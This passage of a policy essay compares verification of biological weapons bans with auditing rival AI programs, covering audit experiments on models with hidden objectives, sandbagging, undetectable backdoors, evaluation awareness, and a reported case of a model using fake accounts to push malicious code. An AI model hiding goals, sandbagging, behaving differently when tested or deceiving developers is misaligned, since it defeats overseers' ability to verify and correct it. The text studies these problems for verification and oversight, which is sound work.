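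This condition sets a minimum level of openness. In the model there is also a maximum. Beyond it, the watching state learns so much about its rival's weak points that it would rather exploit them than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

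Coe and Vaynman count λ toward the cheater's loss because they expect a state that has acquired weapons to reveal them to gain bargaining power. That assumption fits biology badly, since the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons secret for almost two decades after signing the treaty. If a cheater keeps its weapons secret even after acquiring them, only monitoring can expose it, so the other side needs more openness than the model implies.

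How much secret information an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could see a battleship under construction. They could not agree on limits for land or air forces. France wanted inspections, but the British Admiralty warned in 1932 that these might reveal how far Britain's stocks of war material had dwindled.

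Negotiators sometimes found a way around this problem. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned one type of missile that the Soviet Union made at the same plant as a permitted type. The United States designed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles. A similar sensor could not verify a ban defined by purpose, because there would be no specific banned object to detect.

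Coe and Vaynman also offer a different reading of Iraq's behavior, in which it obstructed inspectors to protect the regime. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Organization, which hid the weapons programs but also protected Saddam himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people on inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi leaders worry that granting the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but a disarmed Iraq also had a strong reason to obstruct inspectors. As in the worked example, this was a feature that innocent states also had.

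Their account is less convincing on two other points. They write that Iraq's concealed programs came to light only after the chance defection of Saddam's son-in-law, yet UNSCOM's accounting had forced Iraq to admit making biological agents a month before he defected. They also cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that enough access would have satisfied Washington, but that group worked in an occupied country, and no state would grant such access under a treaty.

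False alarms also make a deal harder to sustain as their number grows, because a state might be punished even though it had complied. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitoring never accuses an innocent state, but they note that a modest number of false alarms would not change their results. In biology, false alarms could be common because ordinary equipment can look suspicious, which gives honest governments a reason to hesitate.

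### Two scales for dual-use technology

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, yet states have limited some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference by two features of the technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When this is hard, inspectors need a closer look. The second is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When many organizations use it for many purposes, a closer look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

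The difficulty of telling military from civilian uses is older than biotechnology. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to judge which machines in some 7,000 German factories were for making weapons, and many could also make civilian goods. Rhein-Metall produced artillery while claiming to do railway work. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought the inspections had worked. That view may be compatible with Rhein-Metall's evasion, since officials can be satisfied with inspections that miss a few violations.

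Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 military technologies on the two scales. Here are some of the results, together with their forecast for AI:

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do armies and industry use it? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, since about 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Limits, at first checked by satellite |
| Warships | Yes | Widely | Limits without inspections |
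| Nuclear technology | No | Narrowly | Close inspection of civilian plants |
| Chemical technology | No | Widely in industry, narrowly in armies | Inspections that protect trade secrets |
| Biotechnology, since 1953 | No | Widely | A ban without verification |
| AI | No | More and more widely | Nothing yet |

Nuclear plants show why the second scale matters. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so outsiders need inspections to know what it is making. Governments could accept close inspection because nuclear work is expensive and mostly separate from everything else a country does, so inspectors who learn all about a reactor learn little about the country's tanks or other industries.

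Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. They place biotechnology there, along with cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the one clear exception to their rule that agreements in this zone fail, but they count it as support for their theory because it has no working verification. That is reasonable if the question is whether states can check compliance, but most governments have still found the convention worth joining.

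These scales are less useful for explaining why the chemical weapons treaty has inspections and the biological one does not. Both industries make goods for much of the economy, and few military units handled either kind of weapon. Mahley gave a better explanation in 2001 when he said that chemical weapons are easier to trace because they need special ingredients and equipment. A scale with only two grades, high and low, does not capture this difference.

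### Where AI belongs

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe expected attempts to control military AI to face insurmountable obstacles. Military and civilian systems would look alike from outside, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings to tell them apart. Governments would refuse this access because the same methods would be in use throughout their armed forces and industries. Vaynman and Volpe suggested agreements on how states behave instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

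They were a little more hopeful in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They still placed AI in the dead zone, but thought governments could partly move it out by requiring military systems to use distinct hardware, markers or safety procedures. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce these standards, and companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. This might work for weapons that states admit to having. It would do much less against a government that hides military work inside a civilian project, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat, because that government would leave off the markers.

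The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, doubts that counting and capping AI makes sense at all. In July 2026 it called treating AI as a class of weapons a "category error" (NIPP, 2026). In its view, AI is a general capability, and countries compete over what goes into it, such as chips, factories and talent.

The same problem applies to chips. Vaynman and Volpe left semiconductors and high-performance computers out of their study because these are not weapons, but an appendix rates both as widely used and hard to distinguish by military or civilian purpose. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) places large computing centers between missiles and biotechnology. These centers are fairly easy to find because thousands of advanced chips in one place need a great deal of power and cooling, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. But finding a center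 does not show its purpose, because the same center may serve commercial products, research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

### Technology or politics

The two theories only partly explain the failure of the BWC verification protocol in 2001. As they predict, the United States feared exposing the secrets of its biological defense program. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the American rejection to concern about proprietary information. That concern played a part, but the main American objection was that the visits would not catch violators. Coe and Vaynman assume that enough access would always reveal cheating. The American negotiators denied this for biology, and if they were right, no amount of openness would have been enough, even for a country with no secrets to protect.

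The theories also help explain why there was a treaty to verify. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can do without inspections when cheating offers little gain. In 1971 the US government believed that cheating on a biological weapons ban would offer little gain, but it was mistaken about the Soviet Union.

The theories explain less well who objected and when. Several governments with large drug industries supported the draft, and the United States had endorsed declarations and visits in 1998. Over the next three years, the American government changed much more than biotechnology did. Iran's demands about export controls had little to do with inspections.

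Some writers think politics explains nearly everything. NIPP (2026), published in August, builds on the strategist Colin Gray's 1992 book, which argued that arms control must fail. On this view, hostile states will not limit weapons they need for their political goals, and Washington tends to overlook violations to keep negotiations alive. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) makes the milder point that one must ask whether adversaries will negotiate at all before asking how they could verify an agreement. Vaynman, who worked on both theories, also gives politics a central place in her book *Enemies in Agreement*.

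The Soviet record counts against the strongest version of this view. In 1987, while Biopreparat was developing new weapons, the same government accepted intrusive inspections of its missiles. Hostility alone cannot explain why it opened one program and hid the other. A missile inspection could settle a definite question while revealing few secrets, whereas an honest inspection of Biopreparat would have exposed a crime. Politics mattered too, because Mikhail Gorbachev's government decided that its generals had been using secrecy partly to hide waste and incompetence.

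Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents of arms control are powerful mainly because inspections are so revealing that each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other's skeptics. This is plausible, but it understates how freely governments choose what will satisfy them. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, to argue that "adequate" verification is a political judgment. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation.

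The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, the one kind that needed inspections. Negotiators on biological weapons could not leave out the difficult cases, because the purpose criterion makes almost every vaccine plant and research laboratory a difficult case.

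## What auditors can find inside an AI model

Inspectors may not be able to learn a vaccine plant's purpose on site, because the plans for its use may be kept in another city. An AI model is different because training can put a goal into its weights, a file that inspectors could copy and test. But an owner can also put a model to hostile use without changing its weights, so an audit of the model can give a government only part of what it wants to know about a rival's AI.

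### Where an AI system's purpose is recorded

A model's weights contain whatever training has disposed it to do. An auditor with a copy can ask the same question ten thousand times, change one word and ask again, and record the internal calculations each time. The visitors who found clean fermenters at Obolensk in 1991 had no comparable test, because cleaning a tank removes the evidence without making the tank less useful. By contrast, removing a hidden objective from a model would change the model itself, at least in the respect that worries inspectors.

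The auditor needs to know that the copy being tested is the one the owner uses. A computer can easily compare two copies by calculating a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash. In practice, the hashes match only if the files do. But someone must take the second hash from the machines where the model runs, which means inspecting data centers. Auditors could also store a copy securely and examine it again when they have better methods, much as scientists sequenced the Sverdlovsk strain from preserved tissue 37 years after the outbreak.

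Few governments would hand over such a copy, however. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the inspector would leave with the model being inspected. Coe and Vaynman's argument that revealing inspections make arms control rare applies especially strongly here. A government would more readily let auditors send questions to a model running on the host's own computers, but they would learn much less that way.

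Auditors can also examine training records, which include the texts the model learned from, the code that ran the training and the rules by which developers rewarded some answers over others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check a ban on certain kinds of AI research, including reviews of training code and data and a duty to keep records and disclose them on request. The same records would help show whether engineers planted a goal deliberately, since doing so should have left traces in their data and messages. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail.

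Scher also suggests that an AI could screen a developer's code and report only the findings that matter for compliance. This would be a form of managed access that hides trade secrets from human inspectors. The inspectors would have to be sure that the screening AI ran every time, was competent, and was not working against them. Another problem is that the host writes the records. UNSCOM could check Iraq's records against those of foreign suppliers, but no foreign supplier has a copy of a state's training logs.

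A model's instructions are easier to change than its weights. An operator usually adds written instructions to every conversation, and the same model may draft polite letters under one set and propaganda under another. An inspector can read the instructions in force on the day of the visit, but the operator can replace them the next day.

The remaining evidence is in how the owner uses the system: which organizations have access, what databases and machines they connect it to, and what they ask it to do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defense contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military applications on general models. An auditor could know everything about such a model's dispositions and still be unable to tell from the model file whether an insurance company or a military was using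 it, so a state would not need to hide anything in the weights.

Model audits therefore matter most for the narrower worry that training has given a model a goal its users don't know about. A government might worry about this if it buys or depends on a rival's model, or if it has agreed with a rival on what their models may be disposed to do.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reports the best-known audit experiment. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers. The researchers set out to produce a model that did this.

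Researchers first trained an AI model on invented documents describing mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. Then they rewarded it for exploiting some of these mistakes. The model put chocolate in dishes where it made no sense, and it also exploited mistakes that the documents described but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggested that it had acquired a general goal of pleasing reward models rather than a set of odd habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the goal.

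Four teams who knew nothing about the model's goal or training then investigated it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used a technique that breaks its internal activity down into recognizable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later built on this result.

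The experiment used only one model and four teams, so it cannot separate the effect of access from the teams' skill, but the pattern is what one would expect. Access to the data was especially valuable because the data included many pages describing the mistakes the model had learned to exploit. The Leningrad institute's files would have been about as useful to the 1991 visitors, and a rival state would have every reason to withhold comparable data.

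Auditors may have more trouble with a model that hides what it can do. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not reliably tell them from the honest ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the study as evidence that questioning a model from outside is not enough. A little further training on the test task brought out the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement alone did not prove concealment.

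### Detection rates in AuditBench

Once a human team has learned a model's secret, it cannot audit that model again, so it is hard to use human teams to compare auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead of humans and tested it on 56 models instead of one. They trained each model from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to have one of 14 behaviors, using four training methods for each behavior. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Others included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behavior when asked.

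The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model at some length and wrote ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An investigation counted as a success if another language model judged any of the guesses right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools, or almost 900 investigations per set.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate, all 56 models |
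|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation and one of three unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same prompting methods, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the internal calculations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Auditors got the best results by having the model continue raw text supplied by a second AI instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or alter the model's internal calculations were of limited help. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models but lowered it by 3.8 points on the hardest group. The honesty tool made results worse in every group, partly because it led models to report faults they did not have, which the investigator then spent time pursuing.

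How much a tool helped depended on the model. Ordinary conversation exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. A tool that picks out concepts in the model's internal activity raised this to 8 by showing the investigator that regulation was worth asking about, and three other tools raised it to 14 or 15. For the model that favored Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped, but one prompting method found the behavior nearly every time. An inspector using only the internal tools would probably have missed the favoritism.

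The investigator also failed when it had good evidence. For a model that faked programming solutions, a tool pointed to the format of programming contests, which was close to the answer, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text method without help, it never tried the method. The researchers think this part of the problem may shrink as AI agents improve. Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025, and a current model would probably investigate better, so the figures should not be taken as a limit on what auditors can do.

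Success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the models as on the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than plain conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model that a government or company might build, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing tools on only one group could create false confidence.

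Allowing ten guesses is also generous. An inspectorate that accused a state of ten things, nine of them wrong, would soon lose its authority. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the benchmark measures how often the investigator finds one, but not how often it would accuse a harmless model. Without that second rate, a government cannot calculate how much an accusation should raise its suspicion. Suppose the best tool, with its 58 percent success rate, also led investigators to accuse 29 percent of harmless models. An accusation would then only double the odds that a model had a hidden behavior, no more than spare capacity raised the odds in the invented example of the thousand plants.

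### Cooperative builders

The AI experiments included disguised targets, which the BWC's trial inspections never did, as far as the record shows. But the researchers who disguised the models wanted to learn from the audits, and they published the models afterwards.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they added their behaviors explicitly, through short, narrow extra training on a finished model. Other researchers have shown that such training changes a small part of the model in ways that are fairly easy to read. A goal that arose gradually throughout training might be harder to find. A state preparing for an inspection would also have more time, money and motive to hide a goal than these researchers had, and would know the published auditing tools. The measured detection rates are therefore probably higher than auditors would achieve against such a state, but nobody can tell by how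 much.

Companies face a similar problem with their own models, because an employee or an intruder might plant a goal in one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes a separate claim to this possibility, which it calls "deliberately engineered misalignment", and rates the risk as low. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post that explains the report's argument, describes the support for this claim as unsatisfying. A foreign inspector trying to rule out a planted goal in a rival's model would also lack the control that Anthropic has over its own staff, buildings and records.

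### The backdoor theorem

A backdoor is a hidden response to a secret signal. The model behaves normally for anyone who doesn't know how to produce the signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one that a computer can finish in a reasonable time even as the problem grows.

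The proof shows that anyone with an efficient test for telling the tampered model from an honest one could use it to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve efficiently. So either no such test exists, or some widely used cryptography is unsafe. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but governments and banks rely on assumptions of this kind.

The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues applies to models of every kind when the inspector can only question the model, and it assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. When the inspector also has the weights and the training data, the proof needs stronger assumptions and covers only some simple networks in which most of the weights are random. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) later extended that part of the proof, under further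 cryptographic assumptions, to language models and to networks whose makers have deliberately scrambled their inner workings. These results show that having the weights doesn't guarantee detection, but they leave open how often an auditor who has them would miss a real planted goal.

The theorem also applies only to tests of a finished model. An engineer could still reveal what was hidden, or an investigator could find the plan in an email. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested having the trainer prove mathematically that it followed an agreed training procedure, so that outsiders could check the training instead of searching the model. This takes a lot of computation, and both sides would have to accept it before training began. A state with something to hide would not agree to that.

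Audits are therefore much better at confirming suspicion than at removing it. Auditors who find a hidden objective and can demonstrate it have strong evidence, perhaps stronger than any the visitors to Russia obtained. A failure to find one is informative only to the extent that the auditors would have found it if it existed. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI audits with nuclear arms control, where trained experts could check physical measurements against an objective standard. They conclude that research on the inner workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

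### Models that suspect a test

Auditing a model by questioning it assumes that the model behaves the same way under examination as in normal use. On December 2, 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

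Developers and testers know this largely because many models write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning is also one of the main things an AI monitor reads when it checks another AI for misconduct. AISI had expected some of the decline. In May its researchers published *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts at AI companies, governments, universities and other organizations to describe how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these foundations were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

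A model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave exactly as it would elsewhere, but an auditor would see the same good behavior if the model were behaving well only because of the test. On its research blog, Anthropic advises readers of its audits to ask whether a model acts in the audit as it would outside one. Its August risk report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluation more often than the company believes.

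During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they had tested, and both saw newer models behave better. In the autumn they disagreed about why, though both were expert, had good access and had no wish to mislead each other. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could the newer models' greater awareness of being evaluated.

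The Soviet institutes needed advance notice to prepare their legends, or cover stories. A model can behave differently during a test without any notice if the test looks artificial, even when its owner is honest. Records of what the model did in real use would avoid this problem because nobody staged those situations. But the owner holds those records too, and they are full of users' private information.

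### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A developer that invites an audit probably has as much reason as any to be open with the auditor. Anthropic's 186-page August report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, an independent organization that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. In response to the company's comments, METR changed only wording and some details of method.

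METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not examine the models or the company's systems for this review. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

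METR was in much the same position as a BWC member reading another member's yearly declaration, except that it could see some information the public could not. In mid-October, Anthropic went further and gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). No British or American visitor to a Russian institute ever had comparable access.

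With wider access, the difficulty became publishing evidence rather than seeing it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they have to take its word. The rules agreed in 1993 gave no one that much information, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept the word of an auditor whose evidence it could not see.

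Access did not settle every question for METR either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, had argued in September that people were talking about verification and auditing before the science could support them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. The BWC's members, by contrast, agreed on the text of Article I, though they later failed to agree on how to check it.

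## Which lessons hold for verifying rival AI programs

A government that feared a rival's AI program would want the access that Anthropic gave METR. It would more likely get a few sites, a tight schedule and the host's explanations, as the British and American visitors did in Russia. But the largest AI models need many thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can count. Most proposals for checking AI agreements start from that fact, and it changes several of the lessons from biology.

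*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that people who borrow from nuclear arms control often mix up two kinds of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear program is really civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's compliance with agreed limits. The visitors to Biopreparat had the agency's task of finding out whether civilian institutes were really civilian, but they had to do it between great powers that each expected equal treatment. An inspector of a rival's AI companies would be in the same position.

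### Insiders

The Soviet program came to light because people who had worked in it talked. An AI program may have fewer people who could reveal it. Developers listed 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and ran the data centers, but the totals are still far below Biopreparat's 30,000 or more.

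But most of Biopreparat's staff could not have exposed it, because only about two hundred officially knew its purpose. A team of 287 engineers who all understood their work would include more potential witnesses. The number of people who could report a violation also depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids secret data centers, then builders, guards, maintenance workers, chip suppliers and accountants could all report one without knowing what it was for. If it forbids a hostile purpose, only the researchers and officials who know that purpose could report it. A government could tell most of the researchers that the work was defensive, as Biopreparat's managers did.

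Automation will probably reduce the number of people a secret AI program needs. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips, a model and a few trusted officials. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government that wanted to cheat could have that training removed, but the people who removed it would be witnesses.

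Both groups of researchers want to make it easier for insiders to speak. Scher suggests rewards modeled on those of the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which addresses one of the fears that kept senior Soviet scientists quiet. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors meet employees regularly in person. An engineer could privately read what the company had declared about her project and tell the inspectors whether it was true. At Koltsovo in 1991, an employee admitted to smallpox research, and senior officials immediately contradicted the admission. Regular private meetings would have let the visitors ask again without those officials present.

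Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only after someone has independently confirmed the allegation, to guard against false informants like Curveball. The harder problem is that private meetings need the host government's cooperation. Iraq also agreed to interviews, but it first made its scientists sign a paper that threatened them with execution.

Scher also proposes that world leaders publicly declare secret AI projects a serious offense, even for people acting under orders. His precedent is a 1973 directive in which the head of the CIA told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration is easy to make, and Soviet leaders avoided anything like it. Biopreparat's scientists say that nobody told them about the BWC. A government with a secret program could still issue the declaration, but it would be telling its own staff that they were breaking the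 rules.

### Preparation time

The Soviet institutes used the months before the first visit to clean up and prepare their stories. Advance notice would matter much less if inspectors had already copied the AI model, but they would still have to confirm that the host was running that model. The visitors at Obolensk did not have this problem, because the fermenters they saw were the institute's real ones.

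Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat checking that the model tested is the model in service as one of three main problems to solve. They suggest running the model inside a protected part of the chip that accepts only software both sides have approved. The chip could then confirm that the weights were the same during the test and in ordinary service. They doubt that today's chips would withstand a determined state, and past attacks support their doubt. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which researchers with small budgets broke leading companies' security features. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

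Data centers are also harder to inspect than vaccine plants, which often show physical traces of a change in work, such as the reinforced halls at Berdsk or the air filters at Al Hakam. A data center looks the same after it finishes a forbidden job, so a surprise visit would reveal little about the previous month. Inspectors would need records that the chips make as they work, or instruments that stay on site.

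Daley gives another reason for constant monitoring. If inspectors learn about a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to be a warning. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at all its nuclear power plants since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for the most important AI developers. That proposal would go far beyond the occasional visits in the 2001 draft protocol.

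### Military sites and the meaning of "site"

An AI agreement that exempted military sites would probably fail as the visits to Russia did, perhaps sooner. The Soviet army needed its own laboratories and trained specialists to use what Biopreparat developed, but a company can give an army a general AI model as a file.

Baker and colleagues' method works by elimination. Inspectors first establish that the host has declared every large group of chips, then account for the work done on those chips and check that the rules permit it. If all of this is true, no large violation can exist. If even one building of unknown size is exempt, inspectors cannot rule out a large violation.

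A limit on the number of chips could hold up better than other rules, because inspectors can check a cap on a country's computing power just by finding the chips and adding them up. A defense ministry might let them count machines at a military data center without showing them what the machines were doing. Baker and colleagues cite a precedent from Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), in which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although this could have helped an enemy choose targets. In biology, inspectors would have learned very little from counting the fermenters at a military site.

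The definition of a site kept visitors out of neighboring buildings at Berdsk and Omutninsk, and it could cause trouble again in verifying AI programs. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a computing cluster by who controls it, so thousands of chips under one owner count as one cluster even if they are in different cities. But where the state owns or directs many companies, the two sides would soon argue over who the owner was. Counting all the chips in the country would avoid that argument.

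Strong inspection rights may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory, and Scher notes that no member has ever done so. He suggests international search warrants instead, which a judge appointed with the host country's consent would approve. These would improve on the Russian inquiry in St. Petersburg only if the judge could authorize a search over a ministry's objection.

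### Reciprocity and trade secrets

Reciprocity might do less harm in an AI agreement than it did in the 1990s, when an equal exchange of visits favored Russia because the Western governments had far more questions. The United States and China both have large AI industries, so each would have a great deal to ask the other.

Protecting secrets would be a much bigger problem. An inspector might leave with the model, and even harmless-looking reports could be revealing. Daley points out that a series of routine totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. The host would also have to consider what a rival's future AI systems could work out from data the host hands over today.

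Managed access failed in Russia because the visitors no longer believed their hosts. The new proposals would partly replace managed access with machines. Baker and colleagues suggest a small, shared data center, where the inspecting side would supply and guard the computers and the host would control everything that left the building. The inspectors' tests would run on the host's model, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would come out.

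This would spare the inspectors from relying on the host's word, but each side would have to trust the equipment. To address this, Baker and colleagues would have both sides use the same simple, public designs and take apart randomly chosen devices. Daley wants any monitoring system to separate the answer about compliance from everything else it collects, and to let the inspected country check what information leaves, a property he calls "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it a conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state.

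### Counting chips

The inspectors in Iraq did their best work by comparing what the country had bought with what it could account for. Chips suit this method better than anything in biology, because they don't multiply and few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares them with the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. AI's other ingredients are harder to trace, because data and algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has countless other uses.

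Inspectors could also check how the chips' time was used. A center with a known number of chips can do a limited amount of work in a month. The operator would declare every job, and inspectors would rerun random pieces of those jobs elsewhere to check that they produced the claimed results. Power meters would give an independent estimate of how hard the chips had worked. If the declared jobs took up nearly all of the available time, not enough would remain for a large secret job.

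"Nearly all" leaves a gap. If a company had 100,000 chips and the inspectors' measurements were accurate to within 5 percent, they could miss work that occupied 5,000 chips all month. That is a small share compared with the share of growth medium that Iraq could not explain. But Scher cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. If the company's chips were H100s, 5,000 of them could run more than 600 such projects at once. Counting can therefore rule out an enormous secret training run but not secret research.

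The count would also depend on who made the chips. Foreign suppliers' records became a weaker check on Iraq once it could make its own growth medium. China can likewise make its own chips, since the Chinese company Huawei designs them and SMIC, also Chinese, is one of the few manufacturers of advanced chips. Belfield would let only countries that accept inspections import the best chips, which would put much less pressure on a country that makes its own than on one that relies on imports.

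Developers also learn to get the same abilities from less computing, so a limit that is strict today will be loose in a few years. Daley adds that some recent models gain new abilities by doing more calculation when they answer, without a new training run. Belfield says his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made large data centers less necessary. Baker and colleagues expect limits on computing to give time for building defenses, but not to hold indefinitely.

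Even a perfect count would say nothing about purpose. At most, power records might show whether a center was training models or running them.

### A full account of the past

An AI agreement could ask for the kind of full account that David Kelly wanted from Russia, and countries could give one more easily if the agreement came soon. Russia could not give one without confessing to a breach. No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, so a country could declare its chips, data centers and past training runs without admitting to anything illegal, an advantage that would last only until the first violation.

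Scher and Thiergart would start with a complete count of chips, based on owners' reports and physical inspections, and then track the chips with cameras or with hardware that reports its location. Chips sold before tracking began would be the weak point. Newer chips are more powerful and companies make more of them each year, so the missing ones should matter less over time, though better algorithms will make old chips more useful.

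An account of past models would be harder to check, because a government could leave a finished model off its list and no supplier would have a record of the missing file.

### An AI counterpart of Biopreparat

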